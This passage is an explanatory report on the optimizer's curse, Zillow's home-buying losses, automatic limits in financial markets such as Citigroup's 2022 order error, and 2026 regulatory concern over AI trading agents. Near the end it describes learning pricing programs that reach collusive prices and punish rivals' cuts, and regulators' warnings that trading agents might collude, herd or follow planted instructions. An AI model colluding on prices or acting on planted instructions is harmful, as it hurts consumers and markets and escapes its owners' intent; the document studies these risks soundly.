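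In this example, the owners select which homes are sold, which economists usually call adverse selection. It is closely related to the "winner's curse" in auctions. The optimizer's curse proper arises when the buyer's own program picks the homes. If the program picks the home with the highest estimate from three identical homes, that estimate is too high by $12,700 on average, rising to $37,600 if it picks from 100. Searching more homes with equally accurate estimates therefore increases the overestimate. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced some of their original figures because of an error in their simulation, but still found that the overestimate shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

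### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism." In practice, this means pulling each estimate toward what the buyer would have expected before making it:

adjusted estimate = average + w × (estimate − average), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the homes' true values. If similar homes average $300,000 with a τ of $30,000, and σ is still $15,000, then w is 0.8 and an estimate of $330,000 becomes $324,000. Noisier estimates move further toward the average. A program that chooses homes by their adjusted estimates will not overvalue its choices on average, provided that its figures for the average value, τ and σ are right.

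Adjusting the estimates is not enough when owners know more than the buyer. If the company offered the adjusted estimates to owners who knew the true values, it would still overpay by about $10,700 on average, because an owner's acceptance is evidence that the offer was too high. The company also has to estimate the average value of homes whose owners would accept its offer, and offer no more than that.

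Such a price exists only if owners will take less than full value, perhaps to avoid months of showings. In the first example, if every owner would give up $15,000 for a quick sale, a company that offered its unadjusted estimate would buy 84 percent of the homes and overpay by $4,300 on average. If it subtracted a margin of about $7,800 from each estimate, it would buy 68 percent and break even before costs. A company that checked its estimates against every home's value would find an average error of zero and might wrongly conclude that it needed no margin.

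### How Zillow set its offers

Zillow launched Zillow Offers in 2018 to buy houses for cash, make minor repairs and resell them quickly, a business known as iBuying. In a shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire, Zillow said it aimed to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker", which required forecasting prices three to six months ahead. Parker and Putzier (2021), in *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, reported that Zillow intended to make no more than 2 percent on a resale, so that sellers wouldn't feel cheated, and to earn its money mainly from fees and related services.

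Investors later sued Zillow for misleading them about this business, and their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) describes how Zillow priced homes. Zillow usually started with the Zestimate, its automatic estimate of a home's value. Pricing staff adjusted the figure, and other models predicted how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. If the owner was interested, Zillow inspected the house and subtracted the cost of repairs to get a final offer. From February 2021, Zillow used the Zestimate itself as the initial cash offer on some homes.

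Zillow employed more than 100 analysts to check the algorithm's numbers against comparable sales, according to Parker and Putzier. This human review reduced the risk of overpaying but made it harder to buy many homes quickly and cheaply.

Zillow also checked its accuracy in a way that could not reveal adverse selection. In February 2021 its chief analytics officer, Stan Humphries, said that when owners turned Zillow down and sold elsewhere, the price differed from Zillow's offer by less than 1 percent. This comparison left out the homes Zillow bought. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, later said that of the people who asked for an offer and eventually sold their home, only 10 percent had sold it to Zillow. In the extreme case, these were the 10 percent whose homes Zillow had overvalued most. With the $15,000 error from the example, Zillow's estimates would then be about $26,000 too high for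 the homes it bought, but only about $2,900, or just under 1 percent, too low for the rest. The real selection was surely milder, since people also sell for convenience, but Humphries's check would have shown a small difference in either case.

### Project Ketchup

In early 2021 Zillow's offers were too low because house prices were rising faster than its models predicted. In the first quarter it earned 5.5 percent on each home before interest, well above the 2 percent it had set as a limit. But it bought only 1,856 homes, falling behind its own target and its main competitor, Opendoor. Parker and Putzier describe a tense meeting that spring at which the head of Zillow Offers declared a "code red".

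Zillow responded with a plan to buy homes faster, called Project Ketchup, which staff took as a pun on "catch up". The plan added automatic increases to the prices set by the algorithm and analysts, including a "gross pricing overlay" of as much as 7 percent. Analysts whose job was to confirm prices found that the system routinely overrode their decisions. Zillow's finance chief, Allen Parker, later confirmed the decision to buy faster, though not these details: "We made a decision that we needed to increase our acquisition pace" (The Real Deal, *Hubris vs machines vs humans*, 2021).

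The complaint draws on anonymous former employees, whose allegations no trial has tested. One acquisitions analyst said he could change other values in his pricing spreadsheet but not the add-on. He recalled pricing a house at $800,000 and seeing the system add $75,000. At first about a tenth of offers had an add-on, and by September 90 percent did. He and his colleagues complained in a company chat channel, where the machine learning team insisted the system was working correctly.

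The employees disagree about where the increases came from. A senior data scientist said that Zillow left its algorithms unchanged and applied the overlays on top, raising offers by an average of 7 to 8 percent between May and July. The analyst believed that the add-ons reflected the machine learning team's forecast of prices two or three months ahead, though he could not say why he thought so. In the data scientist's account, managers overrode the model to reach a purchase target, while in the analyst's account, one model overrode the analysts and the target may have mattered less.

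In the example above, a blanket increase of 7 percent would add $21,000 to every offer. The share of owners who accept would rise from 50 to 92 percent, and the average overpayment would rise from $12,000 to $23,400. Total overpayment per 100 offers would be 3.6 times as large. But this assumes that the original estimates were right on average. If they were 7 percent too low, as they might be in a booming market, the increase would merely correct them. Zillow's managers had good reason to think their offers were too low in April, and much less reason by August.

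A sharp rise in acceptances could have warned Zillow. Inman's *Zillow raced to catch up with Opendoor in a secret initiative* (2021) quotes an employee in southern California who said Zillow was buying 74 percent of the homes whose owners asked for an offer. That figure is hard to reconcile with Barton's 10 percent, unless the employee meant one area in the busiest months, but the purchase figures also suggest that acceptances rose. Zillow bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third. Michigan Public (2021) reported that it sold only 3,032 in the third.

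Parker and Putzier describe one of the sellers, Karin Dorsett of Winter Springs, Florida. Local agents suggested listing her house at $440,000, though they said it might sell for more. One broker planned to charge 5 percent. Zillow offered just over $450,000 and charged 0.1 percent, so she received about $32,000 more than she would have from a sale at $440,000 through that broker. By November, Zillow was asking $467,500 for the house and had cut the price three times.

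### The closure

Zillow stopped signing new contracts in mid-October, blaming a backlog of repairs, and closed the home-buying business on November 2. It announced a $304 million write-down on homes it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for, forecast another $240 million to $265 million, and said it would cut a quarter of its workforce (Zillow, 2021). Barton said the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". He had told shareholders that the errors made Zillow look like a "leveraged housing trader".

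The write-downs were smaller than Zillow had forecast because houses resold for more than it expected. Zillow (2022) put the total for the two quarters at $405 million, $160 million below the middle of the forecast. The company still lost an average of $24,738 before interest on each home it sold in the fourth quarter, about 6 percent of the price, and its home-buying division lost $881 million before tax over the year.

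In October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the investors' suit, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). Its lawyers had denied fraud and said that Zillow had disclosed the risks of a business that "simply did not work out" (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*). Because of the settlement, a trial is unlikely to decide whose account of the pricing is correct.

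### Which explanation fits

Zillow mainly blamed its forecasts. The record partly supports this, because the forecasts were too low in spring and Zillow's prices were too high by late summer. The analysts could not have corrected these errors by checking comparable sales, which show only past prices. An error that affects every house in the country does not average out over thousands of purchases the way independent errors would.

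Managers' targets probably explain more of the loss. Zillow's return on each home fell from a profit of almost 6 percent in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5 to 7 percent, a swing of about 12 percentage points. Zillow must have bought most of the homes it sold in the second quarter before the main overlays began. If the data scientist's figure of 7 to 8 percent is right, the overlays account for more than half the swing. The end of rapid price growth could account for much of the rest.

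Each side in the lawsuit had a motive for its account. Investors had a stronger case if managers had secretly overruled a sound model, and executives looked better if nobody could have predicted the market. According to the headline on Parker and Putzier's article, an algorithm derailed Zillow's bet, but they report that people decided to pay more than the algorithm's recommended prices.

Slow renovations made matters worse, and Zillow was partly responsible. According to the complaint, Zillow cut the scope and price of repair work to deduct less from its offers. One contractor said that Zillow paid $1.35 a foot for painting when Redfin, a competitor, paid $2.25. Some contractors stopped taking Zillow's jobs, and houses sat unrepaired. Holding a house cost about $225 a day, so a three-month delay would cost about $20,000, nearly as much as the average loss per home in the fourth quarter.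 But a national shortage of labor and materials also slowed repairs, and nobody has published how long the typical house waited.

Adverse selection must have cost Zillow something, but it is a poor explanation for the sudden reversal. In early 2021, owners already had information about their homes that the models lacked, yet Zillow was earning more on each resale than it had planned. Adverse selection is a steady cost that a rising market can hide. Outsiders could measure it only by comparing the models' errors on the homes Zillow bought with their errors on the homes it did not buy.

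Competitors in the same market did better that summer. Mike DelPrete, a property technology strategist at the University of Colorado Boulder, found that Zillow's median purchase price in Phoenix rose from $351,000 in May to $475,000 in September. By then its rivals had begun to cut their prices and purchases, while Zillow was paying $65,000 more than the median home price. Zillow may have been buying larger houses, but the contrast suggests that a firm could see the market cooling and respond. It does not show that rivals could forecast prices reliably. Opendoor and Offerpad, the two largest remaining firms, both reported net losses for the third quarter, and Opendoor lost more than $1 billion in 2022, when the market cooled much further.

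### When human overrides help

Reviewers can improve an estimate only if they have information that the model lacks. Sam Chandan of New York University told Parker and Putzier that a model may record three bedrooms but fail to detect that the layout makes no sense. If a reviewer's valuation is as accurate as the model's and its errors are independent, averaging the two would cut the overpayment in the basic example from $12,000 to about $8,500. A reviewer who relies on the same comparable sales as the model will repeat many of its errors, so averaging will reduce the overpayment by less.

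Orchard, another company that prices homes, has people take over from its model when there are too few comparable properties, according to The Real Deal. Orchard's chief executive, Court Cunningham, said the system has to know "when it's confident and when it's not." Like shrinking noisy estimates further, this approach adds caution where the model is less certain, but it would not catch an error that affected every house at once.

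Evidence from other industries suggests that overrides are often harmful. In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, published in 2020, Kesavan and Kushwaha found that letting merchants override a data-driven tool's stocking decisions reduced profit by nearly 6 percent on average. The overrides helped with products whose sales were still growing, where past data are less useful for prediction, but did harm with established products.

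Overrides can also make an estimate worse. When a model has many recent sales of similar houses to work from, small manual changes may add more error than they remove. Reviewers with a purchase target to meet are likely to raise prices too readily.

Zillow's overlays, if managers imposed them, raised prices across the board at the direction of people who wanted to buy more homes. The analysts' checks were more likely to help because they concerned particular houses. The analyst in the complaint said that whenever he reviewed homes that had failed to sell, he found they would have sold at his price. He had an interest in that conclusion because Zillow judged him partly on his accuracy, but comparing prices with outcomes in this way can expose the optimizer's curse. A firm would have to do this for a random sample of purchases, since a review of only unsold houses will naturally find prices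 that were too high.

### The five questions

Zillow based its offers on its models' price predictions. There is no good evidence that a program searched through possible offers or houses for the highest score. Owners selected the overvalued homes by accepting Zillow's offers, and managers searched for a way to reach a purchase target. The software behind the add-ons may have tuned them automatically to win more acceptances, which would make it an optimizer, but none of the employees described it that way.

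The number of homes bought was a poor measure of whether the business was sound. People knew this and still raised the number by paying more. Perfect forecasts would not have solved this problem if managers had still added 7 percent to reach the target. Without the overlays, the models' errors would probably have caused a smaller loss when the market cooled.

More accurate forecasts would have reduced the harm. In the basic example, halving the size of the errors halves the average overpayment. But using the same estimates to search more houses for apparent bargains would have increased the harm, because the house that looks best out of 100 is, on average, overvalued by more than the one that looks best out of three. A stronger system could therefore do less harm or more, depending on whether its estimates improve along with its search.

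Zillow closed the business, so no one knows whether a repaired system would have failed in another way. Its one correction, made in spring, overshot. Managers also cut repair deductions to meet the purchase target, but they did so while the overlays were in use, not after anyone had blocked the overlays.

Managers stopped the buying after several months, although employees had been complaining since at least the spring. Unlike the staff at Knight, they had plenty of time to act. After the pause, Zillow still had to honor contracts it had already signed, and it bought another 8,594 homes in the fourth quarter. It could not return the houses, but it recovered most of the money by reselling them.

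## Automatic limits in place of human review: the record in financial markets

Zillow's managers had months to stop overpaying for houses, and more than 100 analysts to check the prices. A firm whose software sends share orders may have only seconds to stop a mistake. Exchanges and regulators have therefore set automatic limits where a person might otherwise have reviewed the orders. Knight, Everbright and HanMag all lacked a limit that worked, so those cases don't show how much such limits help when a firm has them.

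### Where each limit acts

The first automatic checks on an order are pre-trade limits, which block it before it leaves the broker for the market. The SEC's market access rule (rule 15c3-5), which dates from November 2010, requires US brokers to have several of them, according to *Broker-Dealer Agrees to $12.5M Penalty for Ineffective Trading Controls*, a note by the law firm Kramer Levin. The broker chooses the numerical limits, but must block orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, orders that repeat earlier ones, and orders that would take a customer or the broker past a set amount of credit or capital.

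These checks catch different mistakes. A price check would have blocked HanMag's orders. A check on the size of each order would not have helped at Knight, where the average trade was about 100 shares. Knight needed a limit on the running total, which the capital check provides. A check for duplicates might also have helped, since Power Peg kept sending nearly identical orders.

Exchanges use price bands to limit how far the price of a single stock can move. For most large US companies, the band runs from 5 percent below to 5 percent above the stock's average price over the last five minutes, and no exchange may execute a trade outside it. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

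The band follows the price, so a slow enough fall never reaches it. A share that loses 1.5 percent a minute stays about 3.7 percent below its five-minute average, so it could fall 14 percent in ten minutes without triggering a trading pause. The steepest part of the E-mini's fall in 2010 averaged only a little over 1 percent a minute.

Market-wide circuit breakers stop all US share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 has fallen 7 percent from the previous day's close, stop it again at 13 percent, and end trading for the day at 20 percent. They halted trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

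A kill switch immediately cuts a program off from the market. Since 2018, European Union rules have required trading firms to be able to cancel all their open orders immediately. But a person usually has to decide to use the switch, and Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

As a last resort, the exchange can cancel trades afterwards, but it does so only when the price was far from normal. After Knight's accident, it cancelled trades in six stocks whose prices had moved by at least 30 percent. Cancellation also makes buying in a crash riskier, because someone who buys at a very low price and sells elsewhere at a normal one may have only the purchase cancelled. Trading firms faced that risk during the flash crash.

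### The pauses of August 24, 2015

Price bands had their hardest test on a Monday in 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after steep falls in China. In a research note that December, SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds during the day, an average of nearly three each. Most involved exchange-traded funds such as SPY, which hold a basket of shares and trade as shares themselves.

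Dealers normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its holdings through the same kind of arbitrage that links the E-mini and SPY. That morning, many of the shares the funds held had not opened yet or were also paused, so dealers could not value the funds properly or protect themselves, and they bought less. Some funds fell by more than a third, while their holdings fell far less.

The pauses then slowed the recovery. When a fund reopened at a price far below its proper value, its new band formed around that price. A quick rise toward the proper value hit the top of the band and set off another pause.

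The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered, partly because the S&P 500 uses the latest price of each share, which was still Friday's close for shares that had not opened. At its lowest the index was down about 5 percent, while SPY, which tracks it, was down nearly 8 percent. SPY may have overshot, so nobody can say whether an up-to-date index would have passed the 7 percent threshold. The use of old prices was a problem similar to MakerDAO's delayed price feed in 2020. Exchanges later changed the rules so that a paused share reopens only through an auction on its home exchange, however long that takes.

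### Whether pauses calm prices

Economists had doubts about trading pauses long before the pauses became automatic. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994), in *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*, matched each halt with a period when a price had moved by a similar amount but trading had continued. On the first full day after a halt, volume was 230 percent higher than after the matched periods, and volatility was 50 to 115 percent higher. Exchange officials called those halts themselves, usually because of news, and may have picked the more dramatic news, so the comparison probably makes halts look worse than they were.

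Automatic pauses avoid some of that problem because no official decides when they happen. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, used Nasdaq's order records to study the pauses US exchanges introduced after the flash crash. They found that pauses tend to break a price trend and help traders work out what a share is worth, but that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose afterwards. They also found that traders behave differently when they expect a pause.

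China had an extreme case of traders rushing to sell before a circuit breaker stopped them. On January 4, 2016, it introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. Prices hit both limits that day and again on January 7, when the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule on January 8. Because the two limits were only 2 percentage points apart, anyone who wanted to sell had a good reason to hurry. Chinese shares had also fallen heavily in 2015 without a circuit breaker, so the rule can't explain all of the selling.

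Pauses therefore seem better at interrupting a runaway price than at calming frightened traders. They are still useful when a faulty program causes the price move, because traders have no reason to keep the price where the program pushed it.

### Counting small crashes

If limits worked well, sudden crashes ought to be rare. Researchers have reached wildly different counts, mainly because they are counting different things.

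The best-known figure comes from *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson et al., 2013), which reports 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in US share prices between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day. A crash meant that a share's price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell more than 0.8 percent within 1.5 seconds, and a spike was the same movement upward. Most of the period studied came before the market access rule and the price bands, so the figure doesn't show how well either works.

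Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, found only 148 crashes in 37 large French stocks in 2013, an average of four per stock. They identified crashes by looking for a strong, sustained price trend relative to the share's volatility at the time. In one example, shares of the engineering company Technip fell 2.35 percent in 15 minutes on June 25, 2013, and then partly recovered. The price never fell more than 0.25 percent in any ten seconds that day, so a search for events lasting 1.5 seconds would almost certainly have missed the crash.

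Bellia and colleagues contrast their method with that of an earlier study by Brogaard and others, which labels the most extreme 0.1 percent of a stock's ten-second intervals as extreme price movements. This definition determines the number of events. The Paris exchange is open for eight and a half hours a day, or 3,060 intervals, so each stock has about three extreme movements a day however calm the market is. Over a year, 37 stocks would produce roughly 29,000 such movements, counting both rises and falls, compared with 148 flash crashes in the same shares.

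Comparing one study's count with another's therefore cannot show whether markets have become safer. None of these methods can establish that a price move meets the Bank of England's definition of a flash episode, which Bellia and colleagues quote. The definition requires the move to be out of proportion to any change in the asset's value, and price data alone cannot establish that.

Prices on the Paris exchange had to stay within a collar around a reference price, and an order that broke through it could set off a halt. None of the 148 crashes in the French data triggered either measure. Bellia and colleagues conclude that collars don't prevent flash crashes. That is fair for crashes of this size, but collars are meant to stop much larger moves, and one cannot tell from their sample how many of those the collars prevented.

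As a gentler safeguard, the exchange also paid rebates to electronic market makers that agreed to keep quoting prices for both buying and selling. When several stocks crashed at once, market makers belonging to investment banks sold as prices fell, and slower traders bought. Kirilenko and colleagues, by contrast, found that fast traders mostly behaved as usual in 2010. Both findings may be right, because the French study covers many small crashes and can separate banks from specialist trading firms. Bellia and colleagues think that the market makers feared trading against better-informed traders, and that the rebate was too small to outweigh that fear.

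### Limits too loose to bind

A firm can appear to comply with the market access rule while using limits that almost never stop an order. Merrill Lynch, the brokerage arm of Bank of America, automatically checked each order's quantity, value and price limit, and checked for duplicates, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*. Individual traders could not override these hard blocks, but senior managers of the business units had set many of the thresholds so high that they had no effect.

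Merrill Lynch allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares in one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, the equivalent of 63 days' trading, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). The SEC found that mistaken orders from Merrill had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. ThinkAdvisor's *BofA Fined by SEC for Lapses That Caused Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) reports that the effects included 99 percent drops in the shares of Anadarko Petroleum and Qualys and a drop of almost 3 percent in Google's in less than a second. Merrill paid $12.5 million to settle.

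It is easy to see why the managers chose loose limits. A tight limit annoys a client every time it blocks a genuine order, while a loose one causes no trouble until there is an accident. The people who set Merrill's limits ran the businesses that would have lost the orders. The case also shows that a single broker's mistaken orders can cause a fair number of small crashes without any feedback between programs.

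### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

The most detailed record of automatic limits in operation comes from an error at Citigroup in London on May 2, 2022. Two regulators investigated it: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises UK markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index, instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth $7,684, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

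Three chances for human review followed within about three minutes. The trader first checked a field that should have displayed the basket's value. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of minus 1, and the field read −58,000,000, which looked right. A pop-up box then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The warning about the basket's total size showed no figure because the data was missing. The trader overrode every warning that the system allowed traders to override. A last box showed the true total for the rest of the basket, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

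Automatic limits did more. The order system had hard blocks at $2 billion and at 200 million shares for any one company, and these removed the largest orders. The rest went to Citigroup's trading system, where an execution algorithm was to sell them gradually over the day in line with expected trading volume. The FCA's figures make it possible to follow the basket through:

| Stage | Company orders | Value |
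|---|---|---|
| The trader's mistaken basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop the largest orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refuses more | 7 | $7 billion |
| The algorithm starts selling the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Further checks suspend orders already under way | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders that no check suspends | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares sold before the trader cancels | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

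Blocks and suspensions covered about 94 percent of the basket by value, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion, 24 times what the trader had intended, and lost $48 million. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4 percent within five minutes. The regulators say only that the fall coincided with the orders, but the orders seem the most likely cause, given that it was a British public holiday.

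The per-company limit was poorly suited to this mistake. The orders that got past it averaged about $670 million each, more than 11 times the value of the whole basket the trader had meant to sell. A limit on the basket's total value would have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, most recently set at $4 billion, but nobody had copied it to London. Citigroup also blocked orders sent straight to an exchange if they exceeded 95 percent of a stock's average daily volume. Extending that limit to orders sent through the algorithm would also have been enough.

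Citigroup's price check, like Merrill's limits, had become too loose. It used to suspend an order when the share's price had moved 5 percent since the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it in the following two years. On the day of the incident, the price check suspended only eight orders. Most of the other suspensions came from a cruder check on how fast the algorithm was sending orders.

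The most obvious protection was the algorithm's schedule. Because the algorithm was spreading the $189 billion sale over a day, it sold less than 1 percent of the total in just under 14 minutes. Waddell & Reed's algorithm in 2010 had no such schedule and sold faster as market volume rose.

Human monitoring worked badly. The team that monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did nothing about 284 alerts while its staff phoned around the firm and read newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). That team sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the problem was over. The trader caught the mistake at 9:07, on a risk screen that should have shown a holding of about $1.1 billion but showed minus $800 million, a figure that was growing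 quickly. Canceling the order took several attempts and another three minutes. Unlike at Knight, the screen was accurate and the trader knew what it should show.

Within two weeks Citigroup had put the $4 billion basket limit into the London system, cut the per-company limit to $250 million and returned the price check to 5 percent. The regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. The new basket limit would still allow a mistaken order 69 times the size of the intended trade, so the smaller limits have to catch errors below that size.

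A person made a typing error, and an algorithm carried out the order on a fixed schedule; no optimizer was searching for a loophole. The case reverses the arrangement in Dantzig's kitchen. Citigroup had a person in place to review the order before it took effect, but that person approved $196 billion of it, and most of the protection came from limits that no trader could override.

An earlier accident at the same firm shows one way limits can cause trouble. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that in May 2018 a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its €20 million limit per order. Citigroup's staff saw only the rejected purchase. They split it in two to get under the limit, but got only the first part, for 2 million shares, in before the closing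 auction ended. The sale never went in, so the purchase pushed the price up, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

Splitting a large order is normal and legal, and Citigroup later changed its software to avoid breaching the exchanges' limits. But because orders can be split, a limit on single orders does little to restrict the total. In this case, people found the way around the limit and programmers then automated it. A program that learns from rejected orders might find it without help, which would be an instance of the nearest unblocked strategy, but neither regulator describes this happening.

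### Failures that stay within the limits

The limits in these cases all compare one number, such as a price or an order's value, with another that somebody chose beforehand. They catch sudden, extreme errors, whatever the cause, but miss harm that builds up through steps that each look reasonable. Zillow overpaid for each house by only a few percent, so a price band like those used for shares would have been set off by hardly any of its purchases. An advertiser whose cost per sale drifts from $5 to a stated target of $10 never breaks a limit either.

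Some trading systems cause harm even when they work exactly as their owners intended. In November 2026, the Bank of England's financial stability committee noted that leveraged exchange-traded funds had probably deepened recent falls in South Korean shares (*Financial Policy Committee Record*, 2026). Such a fund might promise twice the daily return of an index. With $100 million of investors' money, it needs $200 million of exposure. If the index falls 5 percent, the exposure shrinks to $190 million and the investors' money to $90 million. The fund now needs only $180 million of exposure, so it must sell $10 million while the market is falling.

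That is a fixed rule with positive feedback, like the one that may have sped up the selling in 2010. Every order has the right size and a current price, so none of the broker's checks would block it. Only price bands and market-wide circuit breakers respond to the orders' combined effect, and they act after the price has moved.

### AI agents in 2026

Regulators are now asking whether these limits will be enough for AI agents, which are systems that use models such as large language models to take a series of actions by themselves. In May 2024, *Monsters in the deep?* by Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed how AI models might threaten financial stability. But in October 2025, Hall told a UK parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no such risk to the system at present (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

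The Bank of England's tone had changed by April 2026. In a letter that lawmakers published that month, it said that risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as more firms planned to use advanced AI. It also rejected the lawmakers' charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

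Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, gave the fullest statement in a speech that June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though that could change quickly. She worried that agents might respond in similar ways to the same trigger and so worsen market stress. She also said that having a person in the loop for every action by an agent was unlikely to be realistic.

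If so, markets will have to rely more on automatic limits, and Breeden raised the possibility of new ones. The Bank is using simulated markets to explore, among other things, circuit breakers or kill switches that would restrict trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not say how such a switch would work. One that shut off only AI agents would need a reliable way to identify them. It might also remove many of the buyers when they were most needed, as firms' own pauses did in 2010. A switch that stopped all traders together would avoid that problem, but it would be an ordinary circuit breaker, and those have a mixed record.

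In November, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. He was describing what might happen with wider use, so the warning is consistent with what he had told Parliament a year earlier. That month, the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions to be limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It also pointed out that agents could strain the system even if each one did what its owner intended.

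In a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October, 80 percent of the financial firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still made. Forty-six percent used agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 percent used agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 percent used agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all uses of agents, so the share of firms that let an agent trade could be much smaller.

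The committee drew on recent incidents, which it did not name. It expected a growing risk that agents would act in ways developers and users did not want as they took on more complex tasks with less human involvement. It called for strong access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing, including by outside specialists. Monitoring failed at both Knight and Citigroup. Access controls are the measure most like a pre-trade limit, because they restrict what an agent can do even if nobody has predicted its mistake.

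Small investors in the US already have more freedom in this respect than most bank traders. On May 27, 2026, the brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts to trade shares, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). A rival, Public, had started rolling out its own version in March, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase followed in June. Robinhood tells customers that it does not control, supervise or audit the agents, and that they bear all the risk of the trades.

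On June 23, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent the SEC 13 questions about trading agents and asked for answers by July 31 (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, order size and positions, or a procedure for approving trades. They also asked whether it had studied the risk that agents with similar training would trade the same way, or that agents would act on made-up information or on instructions someone had planted for them to read.

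The market access rule should already cover part of this, because it applies to the orders a broker sends to market, whether a person or a program wrote them. An agent that tried to buy a million shares instead of a hundred would face the same checks as a person who mistyped the order. The checks would not catch an agent that made small, unsuitable trades every day for a year, and they would do little about herding. If 100,000 customers' agents each sold $5,000 of the same shares in one morning, the total would be $500 million, more than a third of what Citigroup sold by mistake, but each order would look like an ordinary sale by a small investor.

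## Experiments with pricing and trading programs that learn

Automatic limits would not stop two shops from each charging a fifth more than they could under real competition. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices above the competitive level without agreement or communication, and for some years they have been testing whether pricing programs can learn to do this. Unlike the booksellers' fixed formulas, these programs search for profitable prices, so they are more relevant to arguments about optimizers than most of the famous accidents are. Researchers can also run the same market a thousand times and change one thing, which is impossible with the flash crash.

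### A market with two sellers

Many of the experiments use a market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products, each costing $1 a unit to supply. They set prices at the same moment, see the results, and set prices again, over and over. If seller 1 charges p₁ and seller 2 charges p₂, the share of potential buyers who choose seller 1 is:

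share = e^(4(2 − p₁)) ÷ [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

The 1 at the end represents people who buy nothing.

The competitive price, at which neither seller can earn more by changing its own price alone, is about $1.47. The monopoly price, which maximizes the sellers' combined profit, is about $1.93. With 100 potential buyers per period, each seller earns about $22 at the competitive price and $34 at the monopoly price.

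Each seller can gain briefly by undercutting the higher price. If one holds $1.93 and the other drops to $1.66, the second seller's profit rises by $7 to about $41 for one period, and the first seller's falls to about $20. But if the rival responds by returning to the competitive price for good, each seller then earns over $11 a period less than it did at the high price. A seller that expects this response does better to keep the high price. Calvano and colleagues therefore looked for both high prices and punishment of price cuts, since high prices could also come from programs that are bad at making money.

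### Learning by trial and error

Their sellers used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of values. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. That makes 225 possible situations and 3,375 entries in the table. Each entry estimates the total future profit from charging a certain price in a certain situation, with later profits counting slightly less than earlier ones. After every period the program updates the one entry it has just used:

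new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value available next)

Here α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much the future counts. The main experiment used 0.15 and 0.95.

Suppose both sellers charged $1.93 last time, and a program's entry for cutting its price to $1.66 is $600. The program makes the cut and earns $41. The best entry in the resulting situation is $560, so the program updates the entry for the cut to 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (41 + 0.95 × 560), or about $596. The entry fell even though the cut earned an unusually high profit, because the cut led to a worse position.

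The programs choose prices at random at first, then do so less and less often. In the main experiment, a program chose at random two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2 percent of the time after a million.

In 1,000 runs, the sellers ended up with an average of 85 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would earn over competition, or about $32 a period each in the example. The average stayed between 70 and 90 percent when the researchers varied how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. It fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

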